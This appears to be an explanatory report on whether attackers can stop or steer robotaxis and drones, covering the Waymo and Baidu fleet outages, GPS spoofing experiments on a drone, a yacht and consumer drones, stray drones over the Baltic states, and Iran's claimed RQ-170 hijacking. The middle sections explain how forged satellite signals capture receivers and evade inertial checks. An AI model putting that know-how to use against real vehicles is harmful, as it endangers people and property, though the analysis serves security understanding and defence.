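Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure", saying Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service sooner. He also wants regulators to require robotaxi companies to prove they could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo has since added an alert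 for sudden rises in help requests, and a way to tell its cars that a district has lost power, so that they request help less often.

The second stoppage happened on 31 March 2026 in Wuhan, in central China, where the technology company Baidu runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. Police received the first reports of cars blocking the road at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin Global, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026), and traffic officers and company staff went out to the vehicles. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stalled (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026), out of a local fleet of more than 500 (TechRadar, *'I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me'*). Passengers waited for hours, and some videos showed other vehicles hitting stalled cars from behind (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi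 outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026), though police reported no injuries.

China then suspended new licences for level-four cars, which drive themselves without a human ready to take over. The suspension also covered Baidu's competitors. The government halted expansion and new testing projects and told local authorities to tighten safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

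The two stoppages suggest that a jam caused by an attacker would probably last hours, even if the cars could not move. In San Francisco, most of the cars could still drive and needed only a reply from the company, which cleared most of them remotely. In Wuhan, police said the cars could not move, and people had to go to them. An attacker who could cause that kind of failure would tie up more police and tow trucks but would have little control over where each car stopped.

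### What remote staff can make a robotaxi do

Waymo employs about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Even if all of them had been on duty and helping only the 829 cars, each would have had about twelve. Waymo can manage with so few because the assistants don't drive. According to Waymo, they answer queries from the car, for instance by confirming that it may cross a dark intersection, and the car does the steering and braking. An intruder in an assistant's seat could not steer the car, but could keep it waiting by not answering, or could give it a wrong answer.

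Other companies may give their staff more control. Operators around the world use remote access "in varying degrees to monitor and control vehicles", according to a Reuters analysis on LexisNexis. If an employee can drive a car remotely, an intruder with that employee's access might be able to do the same, one car at a time, for as long as the connection lasts.

Waymo can also give orders to its whole fleet. During the blackout it told its cars to pull over and park, then sent them back to their depots in waves. Hughes lacked this power because Tesla's server in 2017 could only move a car a short distance, while a robotaxi company can send an empty car across a city. A few months after Hughes's report, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, joked that someone who hacked all the self-driving Teslas could send them to Rhode Island as a prank.

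In publicly known cases, outsiders with fleet access have stopped vehicles and triggered actions in them, but have steered them only by deceiving human drivers. This is most likely to change through a robotaxi company's server, because its authorized users already choose where the cars go. A robotaxi given a false destination would still yield to traffic and stop when unsure, so an intruder could perhaps gather many cars in one place but probably couldn't make them drive into anything.

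## Can false satellite signals steer a drone, or only confuse it?

An attacker who can't get into a fleet server may still be able to mislead a machine about where it is. Most drones that fly themselves depend on satellite navigation, and a false signal can make one move to correct a position error that doesn't exist. Researchers have used such signals to bring a hovering drone down almost to the ground, draw a yacht off its course and push small consumer drones in directions they chose. They worked from close by and knew where the machine really was. In the war in Ukraine, both sides interfere with satellite navigation over large areas, and many attack drones have gone astray, but the public evidence doesn't show that either side can send an enemy drone to a particular building.

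### How a receiver finds its position, and why others can forge the signal

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. The satellites are around 20,000 km away, according to WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026), so a signal takes about a fifteenth of a second to arrive, and a timing error of one millionth of a second changes the distance by 300 metres. The receiver's clock is much less accurate than the satellites' clocks, so every measurement contains the same unknown error:

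measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × error of the receiver's clock)

A satellite navigation receiver must work out four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from at least four satellites.

GPS satellites broadcast an encrypted signal for the military and an open one for everyone else. Todd Humphreys, who runs a satellite navigation laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives in 2012 that the open signal is like Monopoly money, because it has a detailed structure but no protection against counterfeiting. Its designers published the specification so that anyone could build a receiver, but forgers can use it too. The real signals are also so weak that a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. *SemperFi* (2021), which proposes a receiver that removes forged signals, gives the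 power of a GPS signal at the ground as less than a millionth of a billionth of a watt.

Many receivers compare the signals from different satellites and discard any that are inconsistent with the rest. This catches a faulty satellite but not a forger, who transmits a complete set of consistent signals. The drone that Humphreys's team attacked had this check, but it did not stop the attack.

### Capturing the receiver

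Kerns, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2014) call a drone "captured" when the attacker can eventually set the drone's own estimates of its position and velocity. The definition does not cover control over where the drone then goes, which is a harder problem.

An attacker can attempt the capture overtly or covertly. In an overt attack, the attacker transmits a stronger false signal and doesn't care whether the receiver registers a disturbance. The receiver usually loses the real satellites first, as it would if jammed, and finds the false ones when it searches again. In a covert attack, the false signals at first closely match the real ones at the drone's antenna, take over without an interruption, and only then drift. *Drones in Distress* (2019) summarises the two types and notes that the covert attacker has to monitor the target accurately to match the signals.

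The Texas team's transmitter could align its false signals with the real ones to within a few metres. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build a similar device from scratch in a year. Someone who only wanted to confuse a drone could buy a cheap signal simulator instead.

Capturing the receiver may not be enough, because a drone also carries inertial sensors, which measure its acceleration and rotation. If the satellite position suddenly shows a movement that these sensors didn't measure, the software can reject it. A covert attacker has to keep the false movement small enough to pass for measurement error. Humphreys told the committee that a false acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared might go undetected on a small drone, and perhaps 0.1 on a larger aircraft with better sensors. The position error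 grows with the square of time (half the acceleration multiplied by the time squared), so after one minute it would be 900 metres on the small drone and 180 metres on the larger aircraft.

*Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2024) proves that an attacker who falsifies only GPS can push a drone arbitrarily far off course without any detector being able to tell, even without knowing how the drone's software works. The proof assumes that the drone has only GPS and inertial sensors, so it doesn't cover one that also watches the ground with a camera. It also assumes a strong form of stability, in which flights that start slightly apart quickly converge when they receive the same inputs. Pushing a drone far off course also doesn't mean the attacker can steer it to a chosen place.

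### Why a false climb makes a drone descend

Suppose an operator tells a drone to hover at 20 metres. The autopilot compares its estimate of the height with 20 metres and climbs or descends to remove the difference. If an attacker adds 5 metres to every estimate, the autopilot at first reads 25, descends until it reads 20, and leaves the drone hovering at 15. In general:

true height = commanded height − false addition

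An attacker who increases the false addition to the drone's altitude reading by one metre every second makes the drone descend at one metre per second. The same method works sideways, so a drone whose false position drifts east will fly west.

To use the formula, the attacker must know the drone's true height before adding 5 metres to it. Once the false signal has replaced the real one, the receiver no longer measures the drone's actual movement. Suppose the attacker can't see the drone and transmits a steady climb of one metre per second. The autopilot descends to compensate, but the signal still shows a climb, so it descends faster until the drone hits the ground. Similarly, if a gust pushes the drone sideways, the forged position doesn't change, so the autopilot makes no correction.

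Shepard and colleagues describe false satellite signals as breaking the autopilot's feedback loop. The attacker then has to do the autopilot's job, which requires knowing the drone's true position to within metres in real time, modelling how the drone reacts, and estimating what it was trying to do. In their example, if the operator had just ordered a climb to 30 metres and the attacker still assumed 20, every height would be 10 metres too high. They concluded that making a drone spin out of control and crash with false signals is not difficult, "but fine-grained control certainly is".

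### The White Sands test

The team became interested in drones after Iran claimed to have captured an American spy drone by this method in 2011 (see the next section). The Department of Homeland Security let them test the method on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Their target was a Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about five feet (1.5 metres) long that cost around $80,000 and was also used by police forces.

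The transmitter stood on a hilltop. Shepard and colleagues put it 620 metres from the drone, Humphreys told Congress it was about half a mile (800 metres) away, and UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* says about a kilometre. The drone was hovering at 50 or 60 feet (15 or 18 metres), depending on the account. The false signals captured its receiver at once and made the drone appear to be rising, so the autopilot sent it down. A safety pilot took manual control when it was about 10 feet (3 metres) above the ground and prevented a crash.

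False satellite signals affected the Hornet Mini's estimate of its height, even though the drone measured height with an altimeter, not by satellite. Its software blends all the sensors into a single estimate and used the satellite-reported vertical speed to predict the next height, so the false speed entered the estimate.

The team's claim of "short-term 3-dimensional control" seems fair if the stress is on "short-term". They could push the drone in a chosen direction for a few seconds, which on the scale of control is a trigger with some steering.

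In its statement to the same hearing, the drone industry association AUVSI objected that the test involved a low, hovering aircraft with minimal safeguards, and that an attack would be much harder in real conditions. It added that the attacker must know where the target is and may need radar to follow it, which agrees with what the researchers wrote about tracking.

A second objection is that the drone may have been flying without its best defence. According to Rees (2012), in *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests*, its mode for flying without GPS was off because the test needed an aircraft that relied on GPS. Shepard and colleagues say the drone was in its "stock" configuration, with no special alterations. Both statements could be true if an ordinary owner could also switch the mode off. The objection rests on the maker's account, which also served to advertise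 its product. The test shows that false signals can move a drone that relies on GPS, but it provides little evidence about a drone with a working alternative.

### A yacht that its own crew steered off course

A year later, in June 2013, the laboratory tried the method on the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. UT Austin said the aim was to find out how difficult such an attack is at sea and how easily the bridge instruments would reveal it. *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (Bhatti and Humphreys, 2017) describes how the researchers took their transmitter aboard and sent false signals towards the ship's own antennas above the bridge. Another antenna at the back of the ship received the real satellite signals, so the researchers always knew the true position.

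Wind and currents push any ship sideways, and crews routinely correct for this. The researchers made the displayed position slide sideways at half a metre per second, which looked like an ordinary current. The captain steered to bring the displayed position back to the planned line, which took the real ship off it. At that speed, a ship takes less than seven minutes to drift 200 metres, the edge of the experiment's safe corridor. The researchers then increased the false drift to two metres per second. They stopped it when the ship was 700 metres from its line, and the ship continued on a course parallel to the one the crew believed they were on.

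This comes closer to steering than the White Sands test did, since the researchers chose both the direction and the distance. But they were on board, which solved the tracking problem in a way a distant attacker couldn't copy. They also relied on the crew to turn the wheel.

Bhatti and Humphreys also wrote a program to detect the deception by comparing the satellite position with the position expected from the ship's compass and speed. On the recorded data, it detected the slow drift only after the ship had left the corridor, and the faster drift in time for four of the five test schedules. They doubt that any program could reliably detect a slow drift with the instruments that ships normally carry. Comparing radar echoes of the coast with the chart would help, but the two often line up badly even in normal conditions, and far from shore there is no coastline on the radar to compare.

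The crew would still have seen another ship coming, because collision-avoidance radar measures the distance to other objects directly and doesn't need satellites. A ship misled by false signals is therefore more likely to hit something underwater, which the radar can't detect. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, 31 km off course, with no attacker involved. Its GPS antenna cable had come loose, the navigation system kept estimating the ship's position without GPS, and the crew trusted the display.

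### Different failsafes need different deceptions

Small drones have no crew aboard, so when they lose the satellite signal they follow the failsafe their maker programmed. Jamming usually makes a drone stop and hover above the site that guards are trying to protect, where any explosives it carries are still dangerous. In *Tractor Beam*, Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019), most of them at KAIST, a South Korean university, looked for a way to move hostile drones away from places such as airports instead.

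They interrupted the satellite reception of four consumer models and watched what happened.

| Drone | After losing the satellites | When a signal returns, real or false | Largest error in direction when the team pushed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard | Hovers without them | Hovers using the signal | About 19°, in flight |
| DJI Phantom 4 | Hovers without them | Hovers using the signal | Under 3°, in flight |
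| Parrot Bebop 2 | Hovers without them | Resumes its planned route | 10°, in flight |
| 3DR Solo | Holds its height | Ignores it until the pilot steps in | Under 9°, in simulation only |

The two DJI drones behave like the drone in the worked example. After the interruption they accept whatever signal comes back, and a false drift in one direction makes them fly in the opposite direction. The Phantom 4 also used GLONASS, the Russian counterpart of GPS, and forging GPS worked only after the team disrupted GLONASS.

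The Bebop returns to its route by heading from its estimated position towards its next destination. An attacker can bend its path by falsifying that position, but has to work out where the drone was going. In the test, the researchers had set the destination themselves, and they admit that the result would be less accurate if an attacker had to guess it.

The 3DR Solo is the hardest to hijack because it stops using satellite signals once it loses them, so an overt attack would only stop it. To move it, an attacker would have to take over covertly and then keep the false movement consistent with the drone's inertial sensors. The team managed this only with the drone's software running in a simulator. They also describe a design that lands when it loses its position, so a hijacker who interrupted the signal could not steer it, but they found no consumer drone that works that way.

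A failsafe meant for bad reception can thus help a hijacker. Drones often lose satellite signals between tall buildings, so makers programmed some of them to wait and then carry on with the next signal they find. Noh and colleagues point out that makers didn't design this recovery with forged signals in mind. An attacker can also exploit no-fly zones. DJI programmed its drones to refuse to fly in certain areas, and in 2015 two researchers forced one to land by making it calculate that it was inside such an area.

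Steering any of these drones takes a good deal of preparation. The KAIST team assumed a detection system that tracks the drone and identifies its model, a jammer that cuts off its pilot, and earlier study of how that model reacts. As with cars, an attacker has to repeat the study for each model. An error in direction also takes the drone further off target the farther it flies. A drone that flies one kilometre on a heading 10° wrong ends up about 175 metres to the side, which is accurate enough to move it away from an airport but far too inaccurate to hit a door. The attacker could correct the path during the flight, but only by watching the drone.

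Later experiments have made the deception more flexible without removing this requirement. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* describes a generator whose operator can change the false position in real time with a joystick, which was tested on DJI and Autel drones in a closed chamber. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) simulated attacks using PX4, an open-source autopilot, and found that the attacker must keep predicting the position that the drone's software has calculated. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on robotic vehicles, reports that most commercial models estimate their speed from inertial sensors or cameras, which measure it more accurately than GPS. An attacker who forges only satellite signals therefore controls only part of the autopilot's input.

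### Drones that missed in the war over Ukraine

Ukraine has used false satellite signals to divert the Shahed drones that Russia launches against it, which has tested the technique on a scale no laboratory could. Shaheds are one-way weapons of Iranian design that fly a preset route with the help of satellite navigation.

Ukraine only needs to make the drones miss. A Shahed that comes down in open country no longer threatens Kyiv, so Ukraine does not need to control exactly where it lands.

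In 2026 similar interference carried Ukrainian drones into NATO countries. Ukraine had begun attacking the Russian ports of Ust-Luga and Primorsk on the Gulf of Finland to reduce Russia's oil income. On the night of 23 March a drone came down in southern Lithuania after crossing Belarus. Two nights later, one exploded in south-eastern Latvia and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and the power station kept running.

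Drones crashed in Finland on 29 March, and Finnish police said one carried an unexploded warhead, according to Ta Nea's *Συναγερμός σε Εσθονία και Λετονία* (2026). Kyiv apologised. In May a drone crashed near an oil storage site in Rēzekne, in eastern Latvia.

The Latvian incident had the largest political effect. The defence minister, Andris Sprūds, resigned, and on 14 May the prime minister, Evika Siliņa, announced that she would resign too. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026) says the drones exposed existing deep disagreements over security in the ruling coalition, so they triggered the resignations but were probably not the only cause. On 19 May a Romanian fighter based in Lithuania shot down a drone over Estonia, and the next day people in Vilnius sheltered in underground car parks.

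In another incursion in late November, an unidentified aircraft briefly crossed Latvia's border, and Latvia scrambled NATO jets and launched an interceptor drone. The Latvian army didn't say where the aircraft came from (Vesti.bg's *Латвия и Естония издадоха предупреждения за въздушна заплаха заради дронове* (2026)).

### Did Russia aim them?

Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia redirects the drones into the Baltic states "on purpose", and Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, also calls it deliberate. Russia has a motive, since the crashes strain Ukraine's relations with some of its closest allies, and Russian officials used them in propaganda almost at once. Moscow instead accuses Kyiv of using NATO airspace as cover for its attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat*.

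In March, however, Western officials described the incidents as accidents, and Military Times reported that it was unclear whether Russia was redirecting the drones or defending its ports. Ralf Ziebold of the German Aerospace Center had earlier said the Russian transmitters were meant to protect against weapons that use satellite navigation. Distance may also contribute, because small navigation errors grow over a long flight and some targets were up to 1,000 km from Ukrainian territory.

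The crash sites fit drones knocked off course better than drones steered to chosen targets. Auvere is less than 50 km from Ust-Luga, so a drone that loses its way near the port can easily end up in Estonia. Two drones did hit energy sites, but an attacker who could steer them would probably have chosen more damaging targets. One hit a chimney without reducing the plant's output, and WTOP News reports that the fuel tanks struck in Latvia were empty.

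Russia could also deliberately push drones off course without aiming them at a target. If a transmitter near the port sent signals that gave a position too far to the east, any drone that accepted them would turn west, towards the border. Russia could redirect many drones at once this way without tracking any of them, and the accusation from Kyiv and Vilnius would then be true. Recordings of the false signals could help to settle the matter by showing whether they consistently pushed drones the same way. To steer a particular drone into a particular roof, Russia would need the drone's true position, a model of its responses and some idea of its intended route, as the Texas team did.

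In the wartime cases, false signals did more than stop drones but fell short of steering them. That is enough for a defender, but an attacker who wants to use a drone's force gets a moving warhead that will probably land in the wrong country. The method also requires radio transmitters within range of the drones, which an attacker working only through the internet lacks unless they can take over someone else's.

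### Antennas that can tell sky from ground

Russia had the same weakness and has fitted attack drones with antennas made of several elements. Satellites are spread across the sky, while a jammer or forger usually transmits from one place on the ground. A signal reaches each element at a slightly different moment, which reveals its direction. The receiver can then combine the elements' signals to nearly cancel whatever comes from the attacker's direction and keep the rest. A single transmitter that could once mislead a drone may no longer be enough.

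This protection adds expense, weight and bulk. In 2012 Shepard and colleagues said the extra hardware was the main drawback of such antennas, and warned that even the best defences against false signals are not foolproof. Bhatti and Humphreys thought a two-antenna receiver especially promising for ships, where size and price matter less than on a small drone. The expense can be worthwhile on military drones if it keeps more warheads on course. It may be hard to justify on a cheap consumer drone, so the drones that carry the least are likely to remain the easiest to mislead.

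## Did Iran hijack the RQ-170 surveillance drone?

Iran probably did not hijack the drone, at least not in the way it described. In December 2011 Iran announced that its electronic warfare specialists had taken control of an American stealth drone in flight and landed it almost undamaged. If that is true, Iran steered a military aircraft to a place it chose, which is far more than public evidence shows either side has done in Ukraine. American officials blamed a malfunction. Neither government has published the data that would settle the question, so the debate has mostly been about whether Iran's method could have worked.

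### What both sides accept

The RQ-170 Sentinel is a bat-shaped, unarmed jet that Lockheed Martin built to photograph hostile countries without showing up on their radar. The US Air Force flew it for the CIA and had fewer than ten in operation, according to Government Executive's *Officials* (2011). Operators lost contact with one on 29 November 2011. Iran announced on 4 December that it had the drone, and on 8 December state television showed it with a dent in the left wing and anti-American banners hiding the underside.

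The United States at first admitted only to losing a drone near the Afghan border. Officials later confirmed that the country had lost a drone sent to monitor Iran's military and nuclear programmes, and that Iran had captured it, according to an Associated Press report in the News Tribune. President Obama asked for it back, and Iran refused.

Iran said the drone came down near Kashmar, about 225 km inside the country. American officials had guessed from its projected glide path that it lay just across the border (Government Executive's *Drone was gathering intelligence when it went down in Iran* (2011)). This gap could have arisen without a hijacking. The officials assumed that contact was lost over Afghanistan, but a drone spying on Iran may already have been deep inside the country.

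### The engineer's story

The fullest version of the Iranian claim comes from The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The engineer, whom the newspaper kept anonymous for his safety, said that Iranian specialists first jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot. They then fed it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system showed its home base in Afghanistan. He said they did this without breaking into the control signals, using what they had learned from less advanced American drones that Iran had captured or shot down. He blamed the damage to the drone's underside on a difference of a few metres in altitude between the landing site and the real base.

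The engineer's job was to study the drone after its capture. The newspaper doesn't describe him as one of the people who brought it down, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him.

He had some support. In September 2011 the deputy head of electronic warfare for the air defences of the Revolutionary Guard (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, had told an Iranian news agency that Iran could divert a GPS-guided missile to a destination of Iran's choosing. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told the Monitor that redirecting a drone through its GPS was "certainly possible", though not easy.

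### Could Iran have found the drone and cut its link?

Jamming is the most plausible step, because encryption doesn't prevent it. According to the News Tribune, a US Air Force advisory report from April 2011 called communications links a "primary target of the adversary".

To hijack the drone, however, Iran would first have had to find it while it was still flying normally. Government Executive explains that planners designed each route so that the aircraft's curved surfaces faced away from known radars. A drone that strayed from its route was easier to detect, and easier still as it descended. A malfunction would therefore explain how Iran noticed the aircraft. Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, doubted the hijacking story but found the question of how Iran could have spotted the drone "intensely interesting".

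Iran may have used the Avtobaza, a truck-mounted Russian system for detecting airborne radar that it had reportedly bought. Stephen Trimble, an analyst at the aviation website Flight Global, thought the system could also have attacked the drone's communications link. He also said the drone might just as well have run out of fuel and malfunctioned without Iran's help, according to Fox News' *Iran Hijacked Spy Drone With GPS Hack?* (2015).

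### What the autopilot does when the link fails

Loren Thompson, a defence analyst and consultant for Lockheed, told reporters that the Sentinel's failsafe was to fly back to the base it had left (Dawn). The engineer's method depends on this failsafe, because a drone flying home by satellite navigation will go wherever forged signals make home appear to be.

Thompson thought the opposite, that the drone's software or machinery had probably failed, because it hadn't come home (The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran*). His reasoning is weaker than it looks, because a hijacked drone wouldn't have come home either.

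David Cenciotti, an Italian aviation journalist and former air force officer, raised a different problem in The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011). He wrote that a Sentinel that loses its link circles until the link returns or the fuel runs out, because wind and traffic make landing by itself too risky. If he is right, false positions could have brought the drone to a point above Iran, but it would then have glided down without power, and the Iranians would have had little control over where it landed.

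### Could Iran have forged the position?

The Sentinel almost certainly used the encrypted military GPS signal, which a forger can't imitate without the key. John Pike, director of the security website GlobalSecurity.org, said the idea that Iran had broken the encryption "sounds like a made-for-TV movie", and that anyone able to do so would be robbing banks (Wired, reprinted by UAS Vision as *Experts Sceptical About Iran's GPS Hack Claim on RQ-170*).

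In the same article Richard Langley, a GPS expert at the University of New Brunswick, suggested that Iran could have avoided the encryption by jamming only the military signal. The receiver might then have fallen back on the open civilian signal, which is much easier to forge. It is hard to block one signal and leave the other usable, because the two share a frequency. The method also works only if the receiver's designers allowed it to fall back, and nobody outside the programme knows whether they did. The engineer's account doesn't quite match Langley's, because he told the Monitor that "cracking" the drone's protected GPS had been no harder than another feat he credited to Iranian hackers.

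Todd Humphreys, whose Texas laboratory later ran the White Sands test, pointed out that military drones carry their antennas on top, facing away from anyone sending false signals from the ground. Some of these antennas are designed to cancel false signals.

The drone's inertial sensors are perhaps the largest obstacle. The Sentinel flew from Kandahar, according to NDTV's *In Iran-US-Israel War, The Multiverse Of Copycat Drones*, and Kandahar is roughly 800 km from Kashmar. For the drone to land near Kashmar while its navigation system showed Kandahar, the false position had to be wrong by that whole distance. A covert forger builds up the error slowly. At the rate Humphreys thought might escape notice on a larger aircraft, a false acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared:

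time to reach 800 km = √(2 × 800,000 ÷ 0.1) = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes

By then the false speed would be wrong by 400 metres per second, faster than sound, and would not match the reading from the drone's airspeed sensor. So the forger would have had to make the position jump by hundreds of kilometres, and the drone's software would have had to accept a jump that its inertial sensors had not measured. Poor software might do that, but it seems unlikely in an aircraft built to fly over countries that would try to jam it.

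Cenciotti instead takes the engineer to mean that Iran changed the destination stored in the drone for use when it lost its link. That would remove the 800 km problem, but someone would have had to write to the drone's own computer, a much harder break-in than the one the engineer described.

### Could it have landed there?

An aircraft that lands itself has to line up with the runway and avoid obstacles. Iran would have needed a landing site with the same heading and nearly the same altitude as the runway at Kandahar, and Cenciotti found it hard to believe that the drone had met no obstacles.

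Humphreys called the engineer's explanation of the damaged underside "nonsense". He argued that if the Iranians could forge positions as precisely as they claimed, they could also have corrected the altitude. He concluded that the engineer either used foreign equipment he didn't understand or was making it up.

This objection seems less decisive than the one about encryption. His own team later judged fine control to be hard, so one would expect an attacker who was tracking the drone imperfectly to get its height wrong by a few metres. But a belly landing after a malfunction would cause the same damage, and the banners prevented anyone outside Iran from examining the damage.

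Humphreys objected to this account of the hack, but he did not rule out that false signals could mislead a military drone. His laboratory's page on the interview, UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011), repeats Wired's verdict that the hack would be "Tough, but Possible".

The White Sands test, sometimes cited as proof that Iran could have hijacked the RQ-170, showed that a forger can move an aircraft once its receiver accepts a forged open signal. But the Texas drone used only the open signal and hovered in sight of people who knew exactly where it was. The test is therefore no evidence about an encrypted receiver on a jet at high altitude, or about a landing.

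### The American account

American officials rejected Iran's account but offered few details. One told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous", and another told the Associated Press that "the Iranians had nothing to do with it".

Their main difficulty was the condition of the aircraft. Before Iran showed it, Thompson expected a malfunction to have left "a pile of wreckage" (Los Angeles Times' *Drone that crashed in Iran may give away U.S. secrets*). The drone looked much better than that on television, and Breaking Defense argued that a cyberattack would explain why. Some American officials replied that it had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled it for the cameras. In *Iranians Capture U.S. Drone* (Schneier, 2011), the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote that a simple malfunction "doesn't make a whole lot of sense", but that a takeover through the control link would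 mean a serious failure of security design.

A later explanation better fits the aircraft's condition. After a ten-week review, CIA investigators suspected that one of the drone's three main data streams had begun sending bad information to its operator, and they asked whether the operator had landed the aircraft by mistake, according to Fox News' *US data in Iranian hands after downed drone*. A drone under power and control would come down much more gently than one falling from altitude. General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force's chief of staff, said the service knew the cause but would not release it, and that investigators had examined a combination of pilot error and technical faults (SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn't Down Captured Drone*).

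Investigators never reproduced the fault, which weakens the review. A congressional official said they had looked at it "eight ways to Sunday" and found no Iranian interference or jamming, but they were ruling out an outside cause without being able to demonstrate an internal one. Government Executive wrote in 2011 that officials saw no evidence of hacking, but that it was "not clear how they would know".

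The same article reports that in the first days, the Americans considered sending a small team to recover the drone, because they weren't sure Iran knew it had crashed. They dropped the idea when Iranian troops found the site. This counts against Iran's claim, because if Iranian specialists had landed the drone where they wanted it, they would already have been there. The account comes from American officials too, but they had little reason to invent a recovery plan that they never carried out. Iran's foreign minister said that Tehran had delayed its announcement to test the American reaction.

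### The copies, and what they prove

The IRGC's Hossein Salami announced that an Iranian copy of the aircraft was nearly finished (Shephard Media's *Iran claims successful reverse-engineering of stealth UAV*). In May 2014 Iranian state television showed one, which people familiar with the original dismissed as a model that couldn't fly. Later versions flew, and Israel shot one down in February 2018. An Israeli air force general called it quite advanced.

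In April 2026, US Central Command released a video that appears to show an airstrike destroying one of Iran's copies of the RQ-170 (The Aviationist's *Iran's RQ-170 Clone Destroyed in US Strikes*, 2026). Iran had built only a few. Experts have long doubted that the copies matched the original's sensors and stealth (UNN's *US destroyed Iranian Shahed-171, created after capture of secret RQ-170 drone*).

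The copies confirm that Iran had the aircraft and studied it closely, which nobody disputes. They don't show how Iran got it, because engineers can measure a wing's shape as well after a crash as after a hijacking.

### Other intrusions on military drones

Outsiders have certainly got into military drone systems in other cases, but the public evidence puts those intrusions at the lowest grade of control.

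| Case | What outsiders did, or say they did | Highest grade the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Predator drones over Iraq, 2009 | Recorded the live video | Watch |
| Computers at Creech Air Force Base, Nevada, 2011 | Infected them with malware that logged keystrokes | Watch, on the ground only |
| ScanEagle drone, 2012 | Iran says it took control and landed it | None confirmed |
| Underwater drone, 2026 | Iran says it trapped it by electronic warfare | None confirmed |
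| MQM-170 target drones, 2026 | Iran says it took control of nine and landed them | None confirmed |

In Iraq, Shiite militants backed by Iran used cheap, ready-made software to record unencrypted video from Predator drones. American forces found days of this footage on captured laptops. The US military had reportedly known about such weaknesses since its operations in Bosnia in the mid-1990s. Militants could use the video to decide when to hide, but they couldn't use it to control the drone, because commands travelled over a separate channel.

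The Creech infection is more relevant to an attacker who works through the internet. Crews at the Nevada base fly drones over other continents, and news outlets reported in October 2011 that malware there was recording keystrokes. An intruder in a control station would not need to break the encryption on the link, because the station itself encrypts the commands. Nobody has published evidence that this malware sent a command to any aircraft or had anything to do with the loss of the Sentinel weeks later.

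Iran's later claims follow the pattern of 2011. In December 2012 it announced that it had taken over a ScanEagle, a small American surveillance drone, and the US Navy replied that it wasn't missing any (Common Dreams (2012)). In September 2026 the IRGC Navy claimed to have taken an underwater drone in the Strait of Hormuz. A Central Command spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, said the United States had "positive control" of all its operational drones, according to The Tribune's *Clearly desperate*. He also reportedly said that an underwater drone Iran took that month had malfunctioned (Thanh Niên's *Iran nói 'bắt sống' UAV trinh sát, Mỹ bác bỏ*). Hawkins's statements may be about two different drones, since Iran called this its second, or a broken drone may no longer have counted as operational.

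Iran made its first MQM-170 claim on 29 October 2026 and its second the next day (News' *Iran claims it downed, captured US drone near Qeshm Island* (2026)). On 16 November the IRGC Navy announced an eighth capture (Naval Today's *Iran claims capture of US MQM-170 drone near Strait of Hormuz* (2026)), and that night the IRGC's Aerospace Force announced a ninth (PressTV's *IRGC Aerospace Force captures ninth US MQM-170 drone intact south of Qeshm* (2026)). Hawkins dismissed the first claim but neither confirmed nor denied that a drone was missing, and Iran published video of an intact drone on the ground, according to Báo Mới's *Iran tuyên bố chiếm quyền điều khiển UAV trinh sát Mỹ*.

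These claims are easier to believe than the one about the Sentinel. The MQM-170 costs about $35,000 and is mainly a practice target for air defence crews. Trevithick (2026), in *Let's Talk About The U.S. Target Drone Iran Claims To Have Recovered*, suggests that the United States may have been using it to provoke Iran's air defences into revealing themselves. An aircraft this cheap probably lacks the best protection against false signals. But an intact drone on the ground may also have come down because of a fault, or landed itself after jamming, which would be a stop on the scale of control.

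Iran has had more confirmed success with ordinary air defence than with hijacking. American officials told reporters in September 2026 that Iranian forces had brought down at least two MQ-1 drones within days (CBS News, *Iran downed at least 2 unmanned American aircraft in recent days*).

### What an armed drone needs from people

The Sentinel carried no weapons, so even a perfect hijacking would have given Iran only an aircraft to study. An MQ-9 Reaper can carry Hellfire missiles or gliding bombs (FPRI's *The UAV Enabled Anti Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026)), but the engineer's method wouldn't have released them, because feeding a drone false positions only changes where it goes. Firing a missile takes a command, which has to arrive over the encrypted link or come from the crew's own control station.

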